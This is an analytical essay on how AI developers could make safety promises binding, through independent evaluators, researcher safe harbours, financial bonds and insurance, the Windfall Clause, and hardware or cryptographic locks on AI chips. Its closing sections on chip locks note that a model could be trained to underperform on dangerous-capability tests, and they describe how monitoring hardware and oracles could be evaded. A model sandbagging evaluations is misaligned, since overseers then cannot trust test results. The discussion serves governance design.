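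AI developers could copy most of this without waiting for a law that requires audits. Several developers could pay into a fund run by an independent board, which would assign evaluators and set their fees. Few organisations can assess frontier models, so the assignment would not be very random at first. Developers would also have to trust the fund to choose who enters their buildings. They could keep a right to reject an evaluator for a stated security reason, but only a limited number of times.

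An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

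OpenAI's reply that access will grow addresses Korbak's criticism of the programme but doesn't explain the dismissals, and Boise State Public Radio reports no reason for them. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for helping evaluators, but it is likely to worry the colleagues who remain. In its agreement, the developer could promise not to penalise employees for giving an evaluator honest information, and allow them to sue if it breaks that promise.

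### Safe harbours for researchers nobody invited

Many researchers study AI models without an agreement, using the developer's public products. The developer doesn't choose them or see their work before publication, but it can close their accounts. They often have to break the developer's terms of use, because testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon requires asking it to. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site, saying they had collected data in breach of its rules.

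A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules for responsible research. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds for AI, one legal and one technical. In the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that respected privacy and gave the company reasonable notice of dangerous flaws. In the technical one, the developer would also avoid suspending researchers' accounts, or at least offer an independent appeal. Researchers would need both because a company can end a project without suing, by cutting off access.

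Criminals might claim to be researchers, so a university or an independent panel could check people in advance, and the developer could still block anyone who shared dangerous material. The developer shouldn't be the only judge of who qualifies, because it might approve only researchers friendly to it. Researchers without a sponsor would need a way to apply directly.

Safe harbours mostly help outsiders check what a developer has claimed about the products it sells. They can't replace embedded evaluators, because an outsider with an ordinary account will never see an unreleased model or a failed monitor. A developer gives up little by offering a safe harbour, and rivals gain little from it, so a developer could adopt one alone. Since the safe harbour would normally be part of the developer's own terms of use, it should state that later changes do not apply to research already under way, and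 that researchers can rely on it as a defence if the developer sues them.

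## Can a developer put money at stake on its promises?

An embedded evaluator can reveal a breach but can't penalize the developer for it, and the penalty in California's SB 53 is too small to deter a leading company. A developer could increase the penalty, L in the reneging inequality, by pledging its own money, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. American coal companies have had to make similar pledges since 1977, and several went bankrupt while their pledges were in force.

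### Four ways to pledge money

With a surety bond, the developer pays a fee to a surety company, which guarantees the promise. If the developer breaks it, the surety pays a fixed sum to a named beneficiary, or sometimes does the promised work itself. The surety can normally demand the money back from the developer, so the developer still bears the loss unless it is bankrupt. The surety therefore has a reason to check the developer's finances before it signs.

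In an escrow arrangement, the developer gives the money to an independent third party, who returns it if the developer keeps its promise and pays it to someone else if it doesn't. Nobody has to pursue the developer for payment, but the developer can't use the money in the meantime.

Liability insurance pays people the developer has harmed, whether or not the developer broke a promise. It binds the developer mainly through the policy's terms. An insurer can require specific safeguards, charge more for risky conduct and refuse to renew. A developer might become careless if the insurer covered every loss in full, so policies usually leave the developer to pay part of each loss.

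The fourth instrument is a contract to share future profits. The developer agrees to give away part of any profit above a high threshold, which reduces what it can gain by racing to reach that level. It owes this money whenever its profits pass the threshold, even if it has kept all its safety promises.

### How coal companies guaranteed themselves

American law requires coal companies to restore the land they have mined, for example by regrading and replanting it. Much of this work comes after the mine has stopped earning money, when a company has the most reason to walk away. The company must therefore post a financial guarantee before it starts mining. The regulator sets the amount by estimating what the restoration would cost if the government had to do it.

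GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, describes three kinds of guarantee. A company can buy a surety bond or hand over collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit. Some states also accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay. To qualify, the company needs a history of solvency and either a good credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million or fixed assets of at least $20 million. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its net worth.

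Self-bonds were cheap because the company paid no surety and tied up no collateral. They were also hard to police. Regulators in one state did not always know what a company had pledged in others, so it could exceed the limit unnoticed. A subsidiary could qualify for self-bonding on its own accounts while its parent was in financial trouble, and the parent could then draw on the subsidiary's assets.

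Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with a total of about $2 billion in self-bonds, according to GAO. Public News Service (2016) puts the amounts higher, at almost $1.5 billion for Peabody, almost $500 million for Arch and over $400 million for Alpha. *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* likewise estimates that bankrupt coal companies held $2.4 billion of the $3.86 billion in self-bonds outstanding nationwide.

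Wyoming's experience with one company shows how little a self-bond was worth. In 2015 the state found that the company no longer qualified and ordered it to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt without replacing it. Wyoming could have closed the mine, but that would have cut off the revenue the company needed to restore the land. The state let mining continue without a valid guarantee, and in return got a claim, ahead of other creditors, to $61 million if the company was liquidated, or about 15% of the self-bond.

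Public News Service describes this deal and a similar one, in which Arch's $500 million became $75 million, as cuts to the companies' cleanup bills. According to GAO, however, the company in the Wyoming deal still had to do the cleanup, and it replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the state's order. All three bankrupt companies reorganised, and by October 2017 they had replaced their self-bonds with other guarantees or were expected to.

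Taxpayers therefore seem to have avoided the bill. An industry spokesman quoted by Courthouse News complained that GAO had not found one self-bonded company that failed to restore its land. That is a fair point, but the result depended on the companies surviving bankruptcy. If one had been liquidated, the state would have had to seek its money alongside the other creditors.

Some coal companies had also guaranteed their own benefit payments to miners with black lung disease, and those guarantees turned out worse. GAO later examined three of these companies that went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016, including Alpha. They had posted $27.4 million in collateral, but an estimated $865 million in benefit obligations passed to a federal trust fund. Alpha accounted for $12 million of the collateral and $494 million of the obligations.

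### How the rules changed

In May 2016 the head of the federal mining regulator recommended that states accept no new self-bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016). He issued the recommendation as formal advice in August and planned stricter rules. After a change of president, the Interior Department withdrew the advice in 2017 and said it was reconsidering the rules. GAO then recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

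Use of self-bonds fell anyway, from $3.6 billion in July 2016, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016), to about $1.2 billion a year later. By then surety bonds made up 76% of the $10.2 billion in coal guarantees. Another federal agency had banned self-bonds for metal mines on federal land in 2001, after similar bankruptcies.

Guarantees of all kinds sometimes fell short too. Between July 2007 and June 2016, regulators collected more than 450 of them from companies that had not restored their land. The money covered the work in about 52% of cases and did not in 22%, and regulators did not yet know the outcome of the rest. One cause of the shortfalls was long-term water pollution. Regulators cannot approve a mine that they expect to cause it, so the guarantee leaves out the cost of cleanup. An AI bond would have the same gap if its size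 was based on the developer's own finding that a model was safe.

A developer that announces it will "accept full financial responsibility" for breaking a promise is offering a self-bond. The announcement adds little to the promise unless someone else holds the money or guarantees the payment.

### How large would a bond have to be?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer earns $60 billion a year and would gain a month's revenue, $5 billion, by breaking a promise. Outsiders see half of such breaches and penalise half of those they see, so the developer loses its bond one time in four. Leaving reputation aside, the bond deters the breach only if

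L > G / (p × q) = $5 billion / (0.5 × 0.5) = $20 billion.

| Share of breaches seen (p) | Share of those penalised (q) | The bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.5 | $59 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $20 billion |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | $12.5 billion |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | $7.8 billion |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | $5.5 billion |

The 0.17 in the top row comes from the earlier hypothetical example of an evaluator with narrow access. Revenue overstates the gain, because serving customers costs money, but a lasting lead over rivals could be worth much more than one month's sales.

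No single insurer or surety is likely to guarantee $20 billion for one developer. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The developer would probably have to put up most of the money itself. Anthropic has enough cash, but many smaller developers do not.

Escrow is expensive even for a developer that keeps its word. If the account pays 4% and the company could earn 10% by spending the money on chips, a $20 billion deposit costs it $1.2 billion a year. Raising both p and q to 0.8 would reduce that cost to about $470 million. A developer with a bond therefore has a financial reason to admit inspectors, as long as someone outside the company sets the bond's size and lowers it only when inspection improves.

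### Who decides, and who gets the money?

Coal regulators must inspect each active mine in part every month and in full every quarter, so they usually have evidence of what a company has done. They may still be reluctant to penalise it, as Wyoming was, because they also want the mine to stay open. A government that uses a developer's models could be just as reluctant to penalise the developer.

The evaluator who discovers a breach should not collect the money, for the reason David Friedman gave about cash deposits. The evaluator could report the facts, an arbitrator could decide whether they amount to a breach, and a bank could pay whenever it receives the arbitrator's certificate. Banks already pay this way under standby letters of credit, which postpone most disputes until after payment, whereas a surety may investigate a claim first and contest it for years.

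Who receives the penalty also affects how much the developer loses. If OpenAI paid its penalty to the OpenAI Foundation, the money would stay within the same group of organizations. Paying a rival would be a greater loss, but the rival would then have a reason to invent breaches. An independent fund for people harmed by AI would avoid both problems if the developer did not choose its managers.

In coal mining the money pays for the promised work, so it can largely repair the breach. An AI bond could pay an evaluator to run a test that the developer skipped, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already copied. The bond should therefore be linked to something that comes before release. For example:

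"If the arbitrator certifies that the company released a covered model before the evaluator's report was public, the bank will pay the deposit to the fund within ten days. The company may not release another model until it has replaced the deposit."

Without the last sentence, a developer that had already lost its deposit would have nothing left to lose by breaking the promise again.

American courts might not enforce this clause. They generally refuse to enforce a sum fixed in a contract if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A developer could argue that a late report did nobody $20 billion of harm, and a judge might agree. A statute that required the bond and set its amount, as in coal mining, would be safer.

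### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Recent proposals have mostly favoured insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay for its mistake. He prefers this to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which the largest developers would choose and pay government-licensed verifiers. He objects that the verifiers might be lenient to win repeat business.

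He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Under his plan, the government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would judge the models themselves or hire specialists to do so, and would charge more to cover a developer that was hard to evaluate. They would write one-year policies and reassess a developer that started a major training run or published its model's weights.

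The plan deals well with the evaluators' conflict of interest, but insurers cover only what the law makes a developer pay. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules, although it is still unsettled whether developers or their customers must pay when a model causes harm. If courts hold customers responsible, a developer's insurer has little reason to care about the developer's safeguards. A bill that Wu (2026) describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* would help by making it easier for third parties to sue developers.

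Insurers may not want the business either. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary corporate policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Insurers fear that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build up the market for AI insurance, but Allen wants insurance to speed up the use of AI.

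Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. That is true, but Congress made reactors easier to insure in 1957 by limiting the industry's liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a similar legal cap on liability for a narrow class of AI catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and only the developer would be liable. A cap makes the risk insurable, but the developer then has no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap.

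Weil accepts that private insurers can't cover the worst disasters. He suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages if any of them causes a catastrophe, as American reactor owners must after a nuclear accident. This would also give developers a reason to watch each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses an insurer owned by the developers themselves, which would have a similar effect. But such an insurer might want low premiums and lenient rules, as its owners would.

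Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes for extreme AI risks. Buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose a similar scheme for present-day systems, in which a riskier developer has to pay investors more. Investors need good information to price that risk accurately, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that developers know far more about their models than the market does.

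None of these schemes would penalise a broken promise directly. An insurer could require a developer to follow its own safety framework as a condition of cover, but if a breach cancelled the policy, victims might go unpaid. The law could require the insurer to pay them first and then recover the money from the developer.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause would be a contract committing an AI developer to donate part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed it, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) as a way to spread the wealth from AI. As an illustration, they defined extraordinarily large profits as at least about 1% of world output.

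| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the developer gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a developer that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. A developer with revenue of $60 billion would owe nothing today, even if all of it were profit.

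They thought the contract would be enforceable partly because its terms are clear. Published accounts and an official estimate of world output would settle most disputes. The body that distributed the money would be a party to the contract, so it could sue. The small payments in the second band would also help with enforcement, since a developer that had made them for years could hardly claim it never meant to be bound.

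A developer might avoid paying by moving its profits to an affiliate. O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the clause to all affiliates and calculate profits for the whole group. It is harder to stop a developer from keeping its profits low by spending heavily, or its founders from starting a new company that isn't bound by the clause. Basing payments on the company's stock-market value would make manipulation harder, but the company might owe money in a year without profits.

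Shareholders could also sue the directors for giving away the company's money. Delaware courts usually defer to directors who reasonably believe that a gift benefits the company, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern American case that struck down a corporate donation. They argue that a court should consider the clause's expected cost at the time of signing. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then and eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

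This defence is weaker for a company that has a real chance of a windfall. In an invented example with a discount rate of 10% a year, a 1% chance of paying $488 billion in 34 years costs about $190 million today, while a 10% chance of paying it in ten years costs about $19 billion. But Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, so their directors would find such a gift easier to defend.

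The most serious objection is that no major developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the clause to attract staff and please governments, but these benefits have evidently not been enough. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives some theoretical support for signing early. In its model of a race with no clear leader, a suitable clause can make every developer safe and raise all their expected profits. A developer that thinks it is ahead has less reason to sign.

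The closest real equivalent was the profit cap that OpenAI dropped in 2025, which O'Keefe and colleagues discussed as a possible variant.

Even a signed clause would do little to stop a developer from cutting corners, because a winner with profits equal to 5% of world output would give away only about 16% of them on the illustrative scale.

### A developer that expects to win everything or fail

If being first were worth $1 trillion and the chance of a penalty were still one in four, the bond would have to exceed $4 trillion. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint* for a country that wants to reassure its rivals. Powerful AI could create so much wealth that a deposit that seems enormous today would be trivial to the winner. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as historical artefacts.

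A company could deposit its own shares, which become more valuable if it wins. But suppose that breaking a promise would double the company's value. A one-in-four chance of losing the entire company would not deter the owners, because on average they would still end up with 1.5 times what they started with. The chance would have to be above one half to deter them.

Another difficulty is that a developer could break its promise once it got its deposit back. Patell and Guest suggest holding the deposit for a long time after a country reaches a certain level of AI. They also suggest that a developer keep some of its chips abroad, where it could use them remotely but the host country could seize them if the developer broke its promise. A developer might accept this more readily than giving up $20 billion in cash, though it would have to trust the host country not to seize the chips without cause.

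A failing company is also hard to deter, because its lenders rather than its shareholders would bear the loss of a deposit. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion and has $4 billion in cash and $3 billion in escrow. If it keeps its promise, it recovers the deposit, but its lenders are entitled to all $7 billion. Its shareholders therefore have nothing to lose by breaking the promise for even a small chance of earning $40 billion. Coal companies showed that self-bonds are weakest in this situation. Money held by a surety or in escrow would still compensate the public.

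As a partial answer, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, while the company can still pay, and base them on the size of the disaster that nearly happened. A developer whose model escaped and did little damage would then pay for the risk it had taken. Judges would have to estimate how likely and how costly the disaster had been, and the developer would dispute both estimates.

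Bonds are better suited to smaller promises, such as publishing an evaluator's report before release or giving 90 days' notice before weakening a rule. A developer might gain a few hundred million dollars by breaking one of these promises, and an outsider could easily see the breach. If the gain were $300 million and p and q were both 0.9, a deposit of about $370 million would be enough.

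## Can hardware or cryptography remove the power to renege?

A deposit makes breaking a promise expensive, but a developer that expects to gain enough will still break it. The time lock on Schelling's bank vault removes the choice, because the manager can't open the vault early however much he would gain. Researchers have proposed similar locks for AI developers. Some of the parts are already in everyday use, but nobody appears to have built a lock that would stop a developer from training or releasing a model it had promised to hold back.

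### Sealing a document before training

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common one, the word "hello" gives a fingerprint that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a file's fingerprint quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its fingerprint or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

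A developer can commit itself to a document without revealing it by publishing the document's cryptographic fingerprint. Suppose that in January it writes down a set of cyberattack tests and a rule that it will withhold its next model if the model passes more than 20% of them. The tests would help criminals, so it publishes only the fingerprint. In June the model passes 26%, and the developer shows the document to an auditor, who recomputes the fingerprint. If management had changed the limit from 20% to 30%, the result would not match the published fingerprint.

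If outsiders could guess everything in the document except the percentage, they could try every number from 0 to 100 until one matched the fingerprint, so the developer should add a long random string and reveal it later. The developer could also cheat by sealing ten documents and revealing the most convenient one, so it should publish a single fingerprint where everyone can see that there are no others. The date must also be beyond the developer's control. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using a public blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, to show how old a piece of data is. An evaluator should also hold a copy of the document in case the developer refuses to reveal it.

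A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the text. The tests may still have been poor, the developer may have reported the 26% dishonestly, and it can still release the model. Evaluators may benefit more from sealing than developers do. An evaluator can seal its own test questions so that the developer can't train a model on them, and later prove that it didn't change them after seeing the model's answers.

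### Three keys out of five

Secret sharing divides a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. Take the curve

y = 7 + 3x + 2x²,

which has the height 7 at x = 0. The five people receive its heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so the first three people can work out that the secret is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two people can draw such a curve through their points and any secret they like. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of clock arithmetic, which stops a small group from narrowing down the possibilities.

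The secret could be the key that decrypts a model's weights. If the developer, an evaluator, a university, a state official and a non-profit each held a share, nobody could decrypt the weights to copy or publish them until three of the five agreed. Requiring three shares instead of all five allows for absences. If each holder is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least three will be available 99% of the time, but all five only 59% of the time. Three outsiders could also decrypt the weights against the developer's wishes, so the developer would want to encrypt them a second time with its own key.

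Once three people have assembled the key, anyone who has it can use it again. Digital signatures avoid this problem because each person approves one specific request and nobody assembles a master key. Petrie and Aarne give code that uses this method for a chip's software updates. The code ignores signatures from unauthorized people and repeat signatures from the same person, and accepts an update once it has the required number of valid signatures, k.

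Neither method helps if the developer keeps another copy of the weights. The developer trained the model, so it had the weights before anyone encrypted them, and it can't easily prove that it has deleted every other copy. The weights also have to be decrypted inside a chip while the model is running, so shared keys can control copying only if the chips never let the decrypted weights out.

A large training run could likewise require signatures from several parties before it starts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls this speculative. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one didn't respond.

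### A chip that enforces a ruleset

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the controls into the hardware by putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block it.

The processor would apply a set of rules. One rule might block any training run above a certain number of calculations. Another might let weights leave only in an encrypted form that other approved chips can read, which would address the problem of the spare copy. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the chip's secret keys and, if the designers wanted, destroyed the chip. Petrie and Aarne's suggestions for destroying it include a voltage surge and nanothermite, a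 material that would burn parts of the chip.

Outsiders would use hardware attestation to learn what software or rules a chip is running. The chip would sign a report with a secret key inside its enclosure, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. A developer could also combine reports from thousands of chips to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, without revealing the training method.

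These calculations are hard to count accurately because chips that exchange results can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the chips had done only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose keeping a separate count for each chip to prevent this. A developer might also try to split one big run into several small ones by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as new data. To limit this, they propose delaying outside data unless an auditor has checked it. They estimate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ calculations and a three-month delay, a run ten times the limit would take at least 30 months.

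### A lock with an end date

Either the chips' owner or a group of governments could control the ruleset, but a ruleset the owner controls binds nobody. Petrie and colleagues also describe an option in between, in which the owner locks its chips to a ruleset for a fixed term and can't undo the lock until the term ends. The chips can provide proof to others that the lock is in place, so rivals could each agree to lock their chips if the others did the same.

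Suppose developers A and B lock their chips for a year on 1 January, and both promise to renew the lock three months before it ends. On 1 October, B checks whether A's chips report a new end date. If they don't, B has three months to ask why, alert a regulator or change its own plans. Without the promise to renew early, B might find out that A wasn't renewing only on the day A's lock ended.

Petrie and colleagues admit that an agreement under which a party locks its chips only if a rival does the same would be difficult to build into the hardware. They suggest that the parties take turns locking a portion of their chips. If one party locks 10% and the other doesn't follow, the first has lost little and can stop.

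While the chips are locked, the size of G, the gain from reneging, doesn't matter, because the developer can't use them to obtain it. The benefit of a longer lock is limited, however, because AI chips age quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for about three or four years after the next one is launched. A developer could honour a ten-year lock on its old chips while training its best models on new, unlocked ones. To prevent this, it would also have to promise to lock every new chip it used, and a court or regulator would have to enforce that promise.

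### What exists in 2026

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already sells hardware attestation. Its chips measure their own configuration and sign the measurements. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia offers this on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips as part of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026).

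On 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence service to verify the identity and location of their chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the results are for Commerce Department audits. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

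These checks can show that a chip is genuine, in the right country and running unmodified low-level software, but a developer could still break all its safety promises on a chip that passes. Outsiders must also trust the verdict of a company that sells chips to the developers.

| Device | Position in late 2026 | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | In everyday use | Ignore the sealed document |
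| Secret sharing | In everyday use | Keep another copy of the weights |
| Attestation of a chip's identity and software | Available on Nvidia's newer chips | Break its promises on a chip that passes |
| Proof of which model produced an answer | Google's and Amazon's main model services don't offer it | Switch to a different model |
| Several parties' approval for a training run | No prototype | Train on chips outside the scheme |
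| Guarantee processor with a fixed-term lock | Designed only | Use chips without one |

The fourth row draws on *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use. Without such proof, an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary service can't be sure that customers get the same model.

Petrie and Aarne hoped that guarantee processors would be ready by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed them as plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new AI chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Adding a modified network card to existing machines could be quicker.

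Political pressure might speed this up. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December, would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are and report suspected smuggling, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An industry association that includes Nvidia has called the bill's requirements potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The bill would locate chips without disabling them, but Foster plans another for next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

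A developer that rents its chips has a simpler option that doesn't need a new kind of chip. It could now sign a contract under which its cloud company refuses any training run above a stated size until an evaluator approves it in writing. Cloud companies already cut off customers who break their rules. The evaluator would need a right to block changes to the contract, because otherwise the two companies could cancel it together. The cloud company would also lose income by refusing work.

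### Where the locks would fail

A chip can enforce only rules that a machine can check. It can count calculations or verify where weights are going, but it cannot determine whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate". Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for flaws in software, where the computation may look the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A ruleset could stop training when a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer might train the model to do badly on that test, and nobody has a reliable defence against this. A developer could also get around a limit on model size by combining several models, each below the limit, into a more capable system.

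The lock also covers only the chips that have it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as dangerous models come to need less computing, an international agreement would fail first at finding hidden chips. They cite Epoch AI's work on the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which traced 15.7 million to an owning company but located the facilities of only 15%. Hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. A developer is easier to check than a country because it has accounts, suppliers and landlords. But unless someone checks these, the developer could lock its declared chips and rent others through an affiliate.

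*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. This avoids having to trust the chips, but it doesn't reveal undeclared data centres.

Tampering is a particular danger because the developer may keep the chips in its own building, where it has plenty of time and spare chips to practise on. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest American rating for physical protection. They knew of no publicly reported break of any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to seal because they can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure.

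Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. Ansari therefore recommends seals that reveal tampering, like those nuclear inspectors use, over a search for a perfect enclosure. Such seals are good enough for checking what a developer has done, but they are less effective at constraining what it will do, because a developer that doesn't mind getting caught can break the seal and carry on training. A court could then order the developer to stop, a threat most states don't face.

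Mistakes in the ruleset can be locked in too. Suppose a developer locks its chips to a ruleset for a year and soon finds that a faulty rule is blocking the work needed to repair a dangerous model. Unless someone can change the rule, the model stays dangerous until the lock ends, but a developer that could change it alone would not be bound by it. Requiring approval from three out of five outsiders would be a reasonable compromise, and Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for small adjustments than for a complete rewrite. An update can also change who approves later updates, so the chips should require the most signatures for that kind of change.

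### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A developer could use one to hold the $370 million deposit from the earlier example, which secured a promise such as not releasing a model before an evaluator's report was public. If the program received notice of a breach during the year, it would pay the money to a fund for victims. Otherwise, it would return the money to the developer at the end of the year. The developer couldn't delay the payment by arguing with a bank.

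But the program can't access anything outside the blockchain, so it needs an outside source, called an oracle, to report that a developer has released a model. If the developer chooses the oracle, it can decide whether it has broken its own promise. If three of five independent reporters must confirm a breach, the developer could offer three of them $100 million each to keep quiet and still save $70 million. Hardware attestation would be harder to corrupt, but it could supply only facts that a chip can measure.

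Errors are also hard to correct. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and took roughly $50 million. Most of the people running Ethereum agreed to rewrite its records so that investors could get their money back. The rescue was sensible, but it showed that a contract nobody was supposed to be able to change depended on the consent of the people running the system.

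If courts can reach a company, an arbitrator and a bank can do most of what a smart contract does and can correct mistakes more easily. Smart contracts are more useful to parties that have no court in common. They might also suit AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, include commitment devices among the shared systems that agents may need, but expect these devices to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

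### When a lock makes a threat believable

Schelling's house buyer limited his own options to force down the price, and a developer could use a lock in the same way. It could, for example, set up a system to publish the weights of a dangerous model on 1 June unless legislators drop a bill. Legislators might normally dismiss the threat, because carrying it out would ruin the company's own product and invite prosecution. But if the company has made the release impossible to stop, they have to take the threat seriously. If two developers lock themselves into incompatible demands, both threats could end up being carried out even though neither developer wanted that.

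The people who control the locks could also abuse them. Petrie and colleagues point out that an authority issuing time-limited licences for chips could shut a company down by not renewing them. It could demand almost anything in return for renewal. Ansari expects many countries to reject any scheme that gives one government this power.

Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to approve each rule and having chips accept location signals from more than one country. Owners would always keep the right to run a basic set of harmless programs, although nobody could reliably fix a mistake in that set later. The self-destruct mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely. The safest option is to use the chips only for attestation, which would give nobody the power to stop the chips but would also leave them unable to enforce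 a promise.

These safeguards mostly protect the owners of the chips. To protect everyone else, the outsiders who approve rulesets could accept only locks that stop the owner's chips from doing something, and refuse any that would automatically publish a model or attack a target. Developer A could still make its restraint depend on B's, because resuming training when B cheats only ends a restriction A placed on itself.
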